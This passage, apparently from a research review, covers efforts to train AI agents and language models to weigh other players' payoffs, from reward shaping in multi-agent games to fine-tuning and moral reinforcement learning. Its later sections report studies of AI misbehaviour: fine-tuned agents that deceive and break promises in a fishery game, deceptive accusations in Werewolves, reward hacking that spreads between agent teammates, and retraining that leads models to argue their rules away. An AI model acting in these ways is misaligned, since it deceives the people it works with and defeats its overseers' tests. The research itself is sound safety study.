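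Exploitation is therefore ambiguous in some games, but Stag Hunt helps to separate concern from habit. In the version that Madhushani and colleagues use, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 and the defector gets 2. If both defect, each gets 2. A player who cooperates with a defector therefore loses 2 points without helping the defector, so an agent that cared about both payoffs would stop once it recognised that its partner was a defector. If the prosocial agents kept cooperating there, they were repeating what had worked in training. The same behaviour would be harder to interpret in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating with a defector does help the defector.

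In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues similarly mixed agents trained on shared rewards with agents trained on their own rewards. In open Harvest, a single selfish agent severely reduced everyone else's returns. The cooperative agents had learned to leave sparse patches alone, so they held back even more as the selfish agent stripped the patches, and it ate what they left. In Cleanup, apples grew only if at least three cooperative agents were present, and a selfish agent could then benefit from their work.

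An agent can also score well with strangers without any concern for them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) extended the tests, and 23 teams later entered a contest based on them. In *Beyond the high score* (2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues reanalysed the results using labels for the cooperative skills each of the 51 test scenarios required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The best entries owed much of their advantage to scenarios that required none of the skills in the analysis. Some lower-ranked entries did better where reciprocity or conventions mattered. The winning team had written rules by hand for particular games, so its entry had no learned concern for anyone. The labels were sparse, and some always occurred together, so the estimates for individual skills are rough.

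### What the policy keeps

The shaped reward is used only during training, where it makes some actions more likely than others in the situations the agent meets. The finished policy contains no term for other players' payoffs unless training happened to build something equivalent into the network.

In Coins, for example, a red player can earn a high shaped reward by learning to pick up red coins and ignore the rest. Another could learn that some coins hurt its partner and avoid them for that reason. The two behave identically during training, so the algorithm can't favor one over the other. If a tester changed the rules so that red coins hurt the partner and blue ones didn't, only the second agent would have a reason to switch. The first would keep collecting red coins and harming its partner.

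Several of the results fit the first kind of agent better. McKee and colleagues describe uniform groups trained on shared rewards in which some agents do all the work for the group and keep doing it regardless of who else is playing. Hughes and colleagues warn that training on a group reward fits agents to their particular partners. Their own inequality-averse agents could see every player's recent earnings, so the network at least had the information it would need to respond to others' payoffs. A policy that relied on this information would fail in Melting Pot, which does not provide it during testing.

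It is usually impossible to check a trained agent by giving it a different test, as psychologists do with people. Leibo and colleagues note that policies cannot move between their games, because the games differ in what agents see and can do. An agent that has learned Cleanup can't take the slider measure, or even play Harvest if the two games' inputs and actions don't match. The Melting Pot results provide evidence about behavior with new partners in a familiar game, but almost none about behavior in new tasks.

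### Varying the partners and the tasks

Defenders of reward shaping can reply that agents learn narrow habits because their training is narrow, and that more varied training would fix this. A rule such as "always clean" or "always cooperate" earns a good reward with some partners and a poor one with others. If an agent meets enough kinds of partner in enough kinds of game, the rules that work everywhere should be those that respond to who is affected and how. At some point, learning what helps others would be easier for a network than memorising a separate habit for every case.

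Madhushani and colleagues tested part of this idea. They trained agents on the weighted sum at angles of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees, which produced clearly different behaviour. In a game about eating mushrooms, agents with low or negative angles ate a kind that lost them 0.1 points and destroyed food that others could have eaten, so reward shaping can instil something like spite as well as concern. The researchers then froze these agents and trained a new one to play with them, rewarding it only for its own points.

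In Stag Hunt, the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. With unfamiliar partners it scored 0.876, compared with 0.856 for an agent trained with selfish partners, on a scale where the best agent in each test gets 1. These figures are averages over three training runs, so the difference could be noise. In Chicken, the new agent also learned to adapt to its partner but scored 0.696, below the comparison agent's 0.745. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defected against every partner and scored 0.738, below the comparison agent's 0.777.

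The weighted sum explains the result in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, so an agent needs an angle above 33.7 degrees to cooperate with a cooperator and above 14 degrees to cooperate with a defector. Agents at 60 and 75 degrees are above both thresholds and always cooperate, while those at −15 and 0 are below both and always defect. None of them reacts to what its partner does, so a selfish learner gains nothing by cooperating. Despite their different angles, these partners used only two fixed strategies, and the learner would have learned more from partners that return cooperation for cooperation.

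More importantly, the agent that adapted was selfish. The experiment shows that varied partners can teach an agent to respond to others, but not that they lead an agent trained on a shaped reward to develop broad concern for others' payoffs. To test that, researchers would have to train agents on shaped rewards with many partners under many rules, then measure how much new partners gain from those agents under new rules.

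*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a newer suite, would allow part of that test. It extends Cleanup and Harvest with maps and hidden rules that change between episodes, while the format of agents' observations and actions stays the same. Each game has tens of millions of possible rule sets, too many to memorise. Guo and colleagues describe training reinforcement learners to adapt to these changes as an open challenge. They instead tested eight language models, without any shaped reward.

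In teams of five different models, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river after noticing that others had stopped. The team had plenty of apples, but Claude earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies. In the harvesting game, teams of Claude copies had made the orchard last much longer than other models did. In a mixed team, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow once it saw others taking them. If its restraint had been a habit, it would have persisted, as it did in the agents trained on shared rewards. Claude chose based on the consequences in both games, but we can't tell from its choices how much it cared about the other players, because a clean river produced apples for Claude too.

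## Training language models to weigh others' payoffs

A language model reads every task as text, so it can switch between games and tests in a way that a simulated agent can't. Researchers can therefore try to teach a model to weigh others' payoffs in one game, then check whether the training affects its choices in other games.

Researchers can train a language model to weigh others' payoffs in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they write example prompts with the answers they want, and a training algorithm makes those answers more probable, token by token. The model never plays the game or sees the results of its choices. It may learn the calculation behind the examples, or only the most common answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own choices and the algorithm reinforces those that earn more reward, as it does for simulated agents. Researchers don't have to write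 the answers, but the model can learn any policy that scores well, including one that ignores payoffs.

### A utility function taught by example

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) took the first route with GPT-4o. Before training the model further, they tested it in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's move. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover and 98% of the time in reply to cooperation, compared with 30% and 31% for people. People cooperated more when cooperation paid better, but GPT-4o's choices hardly changed across six sets of payoffs.

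Lu and colleagues' system prompts, which described the model as self-interested or moral, didn't fix this. The model still cooperated at high rates under both. Abels and colleagues had more success with personas, but their prompts nearly spelled out the utility function, while Lu and colleagues' described only a general outlook.

Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o on this formula:

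U = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The moral weight κ was 0 for the self-interested version and 0.5 for the moral one. The second term follows Kant's principle that people should act on rules they could want everyone to follow.

The other player's payoff does not appear in the formula, but it can matter indirectly. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people divides some money. If both would divide it the same way, each has an equal chance of getting the divider's share or the recipient's. The divider's utility is then proportional to own payoff + κ × other's payoff, and a κ of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 26.6 degrees. If the roles are fixed, the recipient has no strategy that could match the divider's, so the formula gives the divider no reason to be generous.

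Each version learned from 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, each with a worked calculation and a final answer. The calculations assumed that the other player would cooperate as often as people had in an earlier experiment, which was 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection.

In one example for the self-interested version, two cooperators get 81 each, two defectors get 38 each, a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 34. A selfish second mover always defects. A selfish first mover expects 47.2 from cooperating (0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34) and 43.7 from defecting (0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38), so the correct answer is to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second.

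### The weights recovered after training

Lu and colleagues tested the trained models in sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. They then fitted a formula that includes κ and two inequality terms, α for the dislike of being behind and β for the dislike of being ahead.

| | κ | β | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
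| Self-interested version, target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested version, result | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Moral version, target | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral version, result | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.01 |

The moral version's κ came fairly close to its target, but the model kept most of GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead. The self-interested version's κ moved away from its target. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set may have been too small, or that κ is hard to estimate when a model predicts that others will act as it does, because the two terms of the formula are then nearly equal. They treat the numbers as a summary of behaviour rather than the model's real preferences.

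In every session, the self-interested version cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second in all six sequential prisoner's dilemmas. It predicted that about half of other players would cooperate after a cooperative first move, and nearly as many after a defection. In one game, two cooperators get 45 points each, two defectors get 15 each, and a lone defector gets 90 while a lone cooperator gets 10. Given the model's predictions, cooperating first in this game earns an average of 27.5 points and defecting first earns 50.3. Defecting first also earns more in the other five games. Even under the beliefs used in training, cooperating first is the better choice in only one of the six.

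Lu and colleagues think the training examples may be the cause, because in many of them the payoffs made cooperating first the best choice. They had selected most of the examples so that the right answer would differ from the answer other types, such as altruists, would give. The model seems to have learned to give the usual answer instead of learning how to calculate the right one. The test's limit of 20 characters per answer may also have contributed, because it left no room to write out the calculation.

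The trust game is a harder test of the self-interested version. A trustee who has received money is in almost the same position as a second mover whose partner has cooperated. The model always defected as second mover, but it returned money 55% of the time as trustee. It also returned money more often when it had more to gain by keeping it. When returning money gave both players 50, the model did so in 40% of sessions if it could have kept 80, and in 82% if it could have kept 90. A fixed concern for the trustor can't explain this, because in the second case the model gave up at least as much for each point the trustor gained.

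Both versions did badly as ultimatum responders. When they could accept 15 points or reject the offer and get 10, the self-interested version always rejected and the moral version rejected 98% of the time, though neither a κ of 0 nor a κ of 0.5 gives a reason to reject. The untrained GPT-4o had accepted about half of these offers.

The best evidence for a learned preference comes from how the moral version played the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10. In that game, one defector and one cooperator together earn 100, while two cooperators earn 90, so a player equally likely to move first or second does better if everyone defects in reply to cooperation. The moral version cooperated in reply to cooperation only 32% of the time, compared with 100% in the other five games. The untrained GPT-4o still cooperated 90% of the time.

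### Driverless cars and price competition

Lu and colleagues also tested the models on tasks unlike the training games. In one, they told each model to imagine riding in a driverless car with a family member or a co-worker, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The self-interested version's average rating was 20 with a family member aboard and 87.5 with a co-worker. The moral version's ratings were 66 and 67.

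Lu and colleagues see the self-interested version's lower rating as a response to personal stakes. But the model was a passenger in both cases, and a self-interested passenger would want a car that always protects its passengers. The model's average rating for such a car was 0 with family and 1 with a co-worker. The moral version's steady ratings are also weak evidence that training worked, since the untrained GPT-4o gave similar ones, 66 and 71.

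In the other task, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. If each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

| Emphasis of the instructions | GPT-4o | Self-interested | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
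| Exploring and undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The moral version's low prices are good for customers, but they aren't evidence that the preference carried over from the training games. Lu and colleagues interpret the low prices as consistent with its training, but the formula predicts high prices, because a seller that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to move towards the monopoly price. With κ at 0.5, two such sellers would each charge about 1.71 in a single round, as would two sellers that each counted the other's profit half as much as their own.

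The fine-tuning also improved results on tests of social bias, resistance to harmful requests and needless refusals, while factual accuracy stayed about the same. Training on a few hundred games can evidently change behaviour that has little to do with payoffs, so a change on a task unlike those games doesn't show that the model learned the intended weight on others' payoffs.

### Rewarding moral choices

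Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) started the second route with *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They used reinforcement learning to train the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward, which they call utilitarian, was the sum of both players' payoffs. The other, which they call deontological, was a penalty for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round.

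Only the utilitarian reward depends on the partner's payoff. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two players' total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating always raises the total, so a model can earn the most reward by cooperating every time, without comparing any payoffs. The deontological reward trains the model to follow a rule about conduct, and two players who defect in every round never break that rule, even though both do badly.

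Tennant and colleagues also trained a model first on its own payoffs, which taught it a selfish strategy, and then on a moral reward, which led it to partly unlearn that strategy. Moral rewards can therefore change a model that already tends to defect, as well as one with no settled strategy.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models in four other two-player games, with new names for the actions. Some of the learned behaviour carried over, so the models had learned more than to repeat a particular word. But the utilitarian model, which had been rewarded in training for the players' joint payoff, also cooperated where this lowered the joint payoff. This means it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise that payoff. When they kept the original action words but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests that part of what the models had learned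 was tied to the words.

An and Du (2025) argue in *MoralReason* that these test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the models had generalised. They used reinforcement learning to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to follow a moral theory in written dilemmas, rewarding both its decision and its reasoning. On dilemmas it had not seen, its agreement with the theory, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

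These dilemmas are more varied than payoff tables, but the test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training dilemmas and had the same two-option format. Claude Sonnet 4 had decided which option each theory favours, so the model may have learned Claude's interpretation of the theories. The first option was the deontological choice in about 75% of the test dilemmas, so unless the order of the options varied, a model that always chose the first one would have scored well.

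Training on moral rewards can also make a model less accurate on moral questions. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained three models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on similar rewards. The largest model's accuracy on 200 yes-or-no moral questions fell from 78.0% to 66.5% because its judgements changed, not because its answers became unreadable. Training it on selfish rewards instead left accuracy at 77.5%, so the moral reward itself seems to have caused the drop. The two smaller models' accuracy barely changed.

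### Why winning more is not caring more

Other researchers train models to do well in social games without rewarding concern for anyone. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model played three games in which one team must find hidden opponents. In Werewolves, for example, villagers vote each day on whom to execute, while the werewolves among them pretend to be villagers. The model first imitated the moves of winning players, then learned from wins and losses through reinforcement learning.

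Its win rate in the training games rose from 33% to 81%. In three similar games that it had not trained on, its win rate rose from 39% to 54%, then fell to 45% with further training. A second run of the same training ended at 38% in the new games, no better than the untrained model. This suggests that some social skills can carry over to new games, but not reliably. The training produced no significant change in simple games defined by a payoff table, the kind researchers most often use to measure concern for others.

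A reward for winning can't teach a particular weight on the other side's payoff. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and p is the model's chance of winning. The weighted sum is then

U = (1 − w) × p + w × (1 − p) = w + (1 − 2w) × p

For any w below 0.5, U rises with p, so a model that puts a weight of 0.4 on its opponents' success should play exactly like a selfish model, or like one that enjoys seeing its opponents lose. Whether a model helps its teammates doesn't distinguish these motives either, because teammates win together.

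The trained model shared information with teammates more openly and coordinated votes with them better. In the hidden role, it also got better at deceiving. The share of its speeches that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% after the imitation stage to 34% after reinforcement learning, and to 40% with further training. It made fewer statements it knew to be false. He and colleagues conclude that it came to prefer accusations that couldn't be disproved from the game record.

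### What weight to aim for

A developer who could set a weight precisely would still have to choose one. In the dictator game survey by Niszczota and Antoniou described earlier, respondents rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice, whether a person or a language model made it. They rated models lower than people for eight of the eleven possible splits, including every split that favoured the model's user.

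A second survey asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it was to reject various ultimatum offers. Rejecting an offer of more than half was more acceptable if the offer came from a model acting for a person than if it came directly from a person. For offers below half, the source of the offer made no significant difference. People found it as acceptable for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that models should not be ungenerous when they alone decide, or so generous that they are unfair to the people they act for.

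These results can't be converted into an angle, because no angle makes an equal split the single best choice in a dictator game. The lower ratings may also reflect discomfort with a machine making the decision, since even an equal split got a lower rating when a model chose it. The participants were judging one-off divisions of money, with no price or contract to negotiate.

In most bargaining, a user's agent can do a lot of good by putting a small weight on the other side's payoff. Suppose a buyer's agent can insist on a delivery date that saves the buyer $10 but costs the seller $40. An agent with a weight above 0.2 would give up that date without asking for payment. A purely selfish agent that bargains well could instead offer to move the date for $20, which leaves both sides better off. Concern for the seller matters more when no such payment is possible, or when the seller doesn't know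 that a choice will hurt them.

A high weight on others' payoffs also causes problems. Earlier studies cited in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that ethical constraints can make models more cooperative but also easier to exploit. In the price competition, concern for a rival's profit leads to higher prices for customers. A weight that covers only the parties to an interaction can therefore harm everyone else, so developers have to choose whose payoffs count as well as how much.

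### Telling a preference from an answer

A model that always cooperates after training could have learned to value the total payoff or only to choose cooperation. Researchers can test which by changing the task so that the two explanations predict different choices. The table assumes the model was trained on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Change to the task | If it learned to cooperate | If it learned to value the total |
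|---|---|---|
| New payoffs: a lone defector gets 8 instead of 5 | Cooperates with a cooperator | Defects against a cooperator, for a total of 8 instead of 6 |
| Renamed actions: the two action words swap meanings | May choose the word it learned, and so defect | Still cooperates |
| Reversed incentives: the action that used to help the partner now only costs them points | Still chooses it | Stops choosing it |
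| New partner: a known defector in the Stag Hunt described earlier | Cooperates, and the two earn 2 in total | Defects, and the two earn 4 in total |

The trained models have passed only parts of such tests. When the payoffs were new, the moral version of GPT-4o changed its choices in the right direction, though not always. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model handled new action names but failed when cooperating lowered the total payoff. *Social Priors* (2026) tests new partners by comparing how much money models send to different kinds of people in a trust game after prosocial or antisocial training.

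The tests should also cover more than one trained weight. Lu and colleagues taught only two values of κ, and a model could reproduce both by learning a separate set of answers for each. A stricter experiment would train separate copies at angles of 10, 20 and 30 degrees and measure the most each would give up for a stranger to gain 10 points. If the training worked, these limits should be about 1.8, 3.6 and 5.8 points, including in tasks whose answers were not part of the training. Another copy, trained on the same prompts with randomly chosen answers, would show how much of any change comes from practice with the games alone.

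## Whether trained concern for others survives new conditions

A deployed agent meets conditions that its training did not cover. It may acquire new beliefs about the people it deals with, a prompt may give it a different character, its teammates may misbehave, or its developer may retrain it for another purpose. Ideally, the experiments on these changes would have started with a model trained to put a known weight on others' payoffs, but none did. They tested trust, rule-following, moral choices or trained tastes instead, so their relevance to concern for others varies.

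### Reading about selfish people

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson changed a model's assumptions about people. They began with 1,625 everyday uses of AI assistants, such as a researcher reviewing the literature in a field. For each use, another language model wrote matching articles, policy briefs and forum threads for four sets, which differed mainly in the users' motives. In the prosocial set, researchers review the literature to make findings accessible to the public, while in the antisocial set they do it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. The third set describes people who pursue legitimate goals of their own, and the fourth describes people who just want the task done.

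The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, for each set of documents, training each copy on about 12,000 documents from its set. Each copy then played the trustor in a trust game, where it could send up to $10 and the amount sent was tripled, as usual.

When the copies knew nothing about the other player's past, the prosocial ones sent more than the antisocial ones to people and to AI users. But even the antisocial copies sent an unfamiliar person $3.47 on average, more than the original Qwen's $1.54. Their answers to a trust questionnaire had moved the other way, falling from 4.0 to 1.7 on a five-point scale.

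The differences were larger when the models received a record of ten earlier exchanges. In some versions, a random device with the same record determined how much money came back, and the other participant kept the rest.

| Who decides the return, and their record | Original | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Device, exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |
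| Person, generous | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI user, generous | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Device, generous | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |

After an exploitative record, the antisocial copies sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 when a device decided how much to return. Whatever the device did not return went to the other participant, so the copies were giving most of their money to someone who would probably keep nearly all of the tripled amount. A model that had stopped caring about other people's gains, or had come to resent them, would have sent little in both cases.

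One explanation is that the antisocial copies expect a person to keep exploiting others but a device's luck to change. Another is that they withhold money from people who have treated others badly, the kind of reciprocity Ackermann and colleagues measured in people. Either way, a model's beliefs about people can change how much it gives them, even if the weight it puts on their payoffs stays the same.

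The models' forecasts fit this account less well. The original Qwen predicted that an unfamiliar person would return $11.30 if it sent the full $10. Given that forecast, even a selfish player should send money, yet Qwen sent only $1.54. After a generous record from an AI user, both kinds of copies expected about $15 back from sending everything, but the prosocial copies sent more than twice as much as the others. Kumar and colleagues asked for forecasts in a separate conversation, and a model may not make one when it decides what to send. The experiment shows that training on beliefs about people changes how much a model gives, but not that it does so by changing how much money the model expects back.

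More evidence about a partner did not always reduce the effect of training. After three exploitative exchanges, both kinds of copies sent nothing. After ten, the prosocial copies went back to sending $4.3, which is hard to justify given the longer record of exploitation.

In a dictator game, the recipient can't repay the gift. The gift was still tripled in this version, so an agent that follows the weighted sum should give everything if its angle is above 18.4 degrees and nothing if it is below. The original Qwen gave nothing. The antisocial copies gave a person $3.02 on average and an AI user $0.87, but the three copies differed widely. The spread of the gifts to AI users is consistent with two copies giving nothing and one giving about $2.60. The prosocial copies gave AI users more on average. Three copies of each kind are too few to tell whether the documents changed the models' concern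 for others as well as their beliefs.

### How far the effect spread

The documents were about why people use AI assistants, but they had effects far outside that subject, most clearly in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish for up to 12 months. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the stock returns to 100.

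| Group | Runs that reached month 12 | Average months | Catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 113 tons |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 109 tons |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 34 tons |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 82 tons |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 20 tons |

A single antisocial agent led all 15 of its groups to exhaust the lake. It caught 23 tons on average in the first month, while the others caught 10 each. In every run, its private notes from that month included a plan to mislead the group. When it promised to limit its catch, it broke the promise the next month 82% of the time.

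Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Every agent was prompted to maximise its own long-term income, and the equality scores for these groups imply that the antisocial agent caught roughly 60 tons in total, about half of what each agent caught when five original agents fished together. The antisocial agent also kept overfishing after it had seen the others take only their share, so it had little reason to fish first for fear that they would strip the lake.

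The antisocial copies also gave manipulative answers more often on a test of Machiavellianism, 96% of the time compared with 22% for the original model. The researchers then had models choose between tasks that would benefit different people. Preferences fitted to those choices imply that the original Qwen would help its user rather than a third party about 83% of the time, compared with 54% for the antisocial copies.

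The models might have been imitating AI assistants, since documents about people who exploit others through an assistant also imply that the assistant goes along with it. To test this, Kumar and colleagues generated a new antisocial set that left out descriptions of how assistants behave. Copies trained on it also exhausted the lake in every run. But copies with the same training gave a person $9.39 of their $10 in the dictator game, so anyone who tested them only with that game would have judged them exceptionally generous.

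Some of the damage in the fishery may have come from fine-tuning itself. Even groups of prosocial copies didn't last as long as groups of original agents, and the fine-tuned models often failed to follow the simulation's format until the researchers gave them extra training. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the effect of the single antisocial agent, since a single prosocial agent, which was also fine-tuned, did almost no harm.

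The researchers repeated the study with another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Prosocial copies again sent an unfamiliar person more than antisocial copies did ($3.4 against $1.1), and one antisocial agent again ruined all 15 of its fishing groups. Several other results did not replicate:

- Antisocial OLMo sent an unfamiliar person less than the original OLMo did, whereas antisocial Qwen had sent more than the original Qwen.
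- Prosocial OLMo expected slightly less back than antisocial OLMo, although it sent more.
- Antisocial OLMo sent more to an exploitative device than to an exploitative person ($3.5 against $1.5), but prosocial OLMo sent the device even more ($6.5).
- All 15 groups of prosocial OLMo agents exhausted the lake, and the original OLMo reached month 12 in only three of five runs. With one prosocial agent among four original ones, seven of 15 groups got that far.

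In the nearest human evidence, Pletzer and colleagues found a strong correlation between expecting cooperation and cooperating, but this doesn't establish the cause. Kumar and colleagues chose which documents each copy read, so they can attribute the differences between copies to the documents, though not to expectations alone. Castillo and Hernandez followed rural households through the pandemic and found that they also lost trust in other people for years. But none of the human studies described earlier tested whether people who lose trust also become more deceitful, as the antisocial copies did.

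### Hostile personas

A prompt can change an agent's apparent values without changing its training. Singh tested whether moral training protects a model when a prompt assigns it a character hostile to ethics.

The models had trained in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner that copied their previous move. Some received only their own payoff as a reward. Others also received a moral reward, either for their actions or for the quality of their moral reasoning as judged by another model. A control group received random rewards. Singh then gave the models written scenarios in which each option had a score for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and fairness.

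Hostile personas made the untrained models choose much less ethical options. In the largest model, training on either kind of moral reward greatly reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Training on selfish or random rewards barely reduced it. The two smaller models showed the same tendency, though for one the difference could have been due to chance.

Exposure to hostile personas during training was not enough to teach the models to ignore such prompts. In the main comparison with random rewards, a quarter of the training games included these personas. The control group saw the same ones and became no more resistant.

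It is less clear what the models learned from the moral reward. The largest model cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so training could not raise that rate much. The scenario scores also combine concern for others with honesty and fairness, so a model could score higher without giving more weight to others' payoffs.

Developers may not want a model to resist every persona, because they also use personas to make an agent more or less generous. Singh tested only hostile personas, so we don't know whether the same training would make a model ignore a legitimate instruction to bargain harder for its user.

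People also behave differently when their role or the apparent norm changes, as they did in dictator games that added an option to take money. But a dictator who sees a new option still has the same upbringing and habits. No experiment replaces a person's character with a paragraph of instructions just before they choose, so there is no human figure to compare with these results.

### Teammates who cheat

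Agents increasingly work in teams, where each can see what the others have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) studied how this affects reward hacking, which is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade any workaround, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Some agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the system had accepted each submission.

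Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

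These effects are large, but cheating is only indirect evidence about concern for others, because the task gives no payoff for anyone else. Bad code might harm a user, but the agent has no information about who would use it or how it would affect them. Vaid offers two explanations for the spread, and neither requires the agents to care less about others.

Agents may cheat because they think they have permission. The instructions forbid cheating, but an accepted cheat suggests that the people in charge don't mind. When agents working alone were given a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. An agent that cared a lot about its user could still cheat if it thought the user wanted the test to pass.

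The other explanation is that agents learn how to cheat from the record. Every honest attempt fails, and the cheat shows them code that passes. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in that setup still cheated. Testers could make the experiment a closer test of concern for others by naming a person the faulty code would harm and varying how much that person stood to lose.

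The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also mostly ended with the conversation. The agents' training did not change during the experiments, so any influence had to come from the text they were given. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A developer can therefore remove most of the influence by starting a new conversation, which wouldn't work if the model's training had changed.

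Teammates can also change what an agent's choices achieve. In the orchard game, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped sparing apples once its teammates took them, and an agent with a fixed weight on others' payoffs could do the same. In Vaid's task, an honest report is just as useful after a teammate cheats, so a change in what honesty achieves can't explain why agents copied the cheating.

Vaid cites research on social norms in which people, too, broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had done so. But no people attempted Vaid's programming task, so we can't say whether agents are more easily influenced than people.

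### Later training that rewards the opposite

Unlike prompts and teammates, further training can overwrite a model's earlier training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

The researchers first trained the model to follow a short constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. The last two were useful because the original model had neither preference, which made it easy to measure what the training had added. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on example answers, and then through reinforcement learning with another model as the judge.

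They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking a rule. One version rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written as maths problems, while still penalising it for answering them in plain form. The other used programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating.

| Trained behaviour | After the opposing rewards |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests written as maths | Lost almost completely |
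| Not cheating on programming tasks | Lost: the model learned to cheat |
| Not gaming the grading of short written tasks | Partly kept: gamed about half as often as the original model after the same rewards |
| Honesty on factual questions | Mostly kept after the harmful-request training; one version lied more after the programming tasks |
| Preference for certain cheeses | Mostly kept |
| Preference for America | Often weakened, even without an opposing reward |

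Character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. After 60 steps of the harmful-request training, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of the maths versions, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. A model trained without the rule against harm changed just as slowly, so the slowdown didn't depend on that rule.

The researchers also tried rewarding adherence to the constitution alongside the opposing behaviour. This further slowed the rise in harmful answers, though the rate still reached 65%, and it did not reduce cheating on programming tasks. The questions about the constitution were single exchanges, while the programming tasks took many steps, so what the model learned from the questions may not have carried over.

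By the end of this training, 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% of the original model's harmful answers after the same training. The constitution-trained models could still refer to their rules but interpreted them so narrowly that the rules no longer prevented anything. If trained concern for others failed in the same way, an agent might still state that it weighs the other side's interests, then find a reason why they don't count in the deal at hand. Testers would have to look at what the agent gives up as well as the principles it states.

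None of the five rules sets a weight on others' payoffs, though the rule against harm comes close. The results suggest that such a weight would be most at risk in situations where later training rewards ignoring it. An agent trained to maximise its user's profit in negotiations could become ruthless there and remain considerate elsewhere. But traits can also weaken when nothing in the new training opposes them, as the preference for America did. The study used one small model and a single round of character training per version of the constitution, so we can't tell from it which traits are most likely to fade.

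Other studies of persistence have found mixed results. Khursheed and colleagues cite work in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later training for skills, and other work in which a small amount of conflicting data erased the effects of earlier alignment training. They suggest that character training may have lasted in some earlier studies because later training did not reward the opposite behaviour.

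*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from training that did favour harmful behaviour. The researchers used reinforcement learning to strengthen a model's beneficial traits, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. The model became worse at health questions, but on broader tests of alignment it declined much less than a copy fine-tuned without the earlier reinforcement learning. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary.

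### Goals learned one after another

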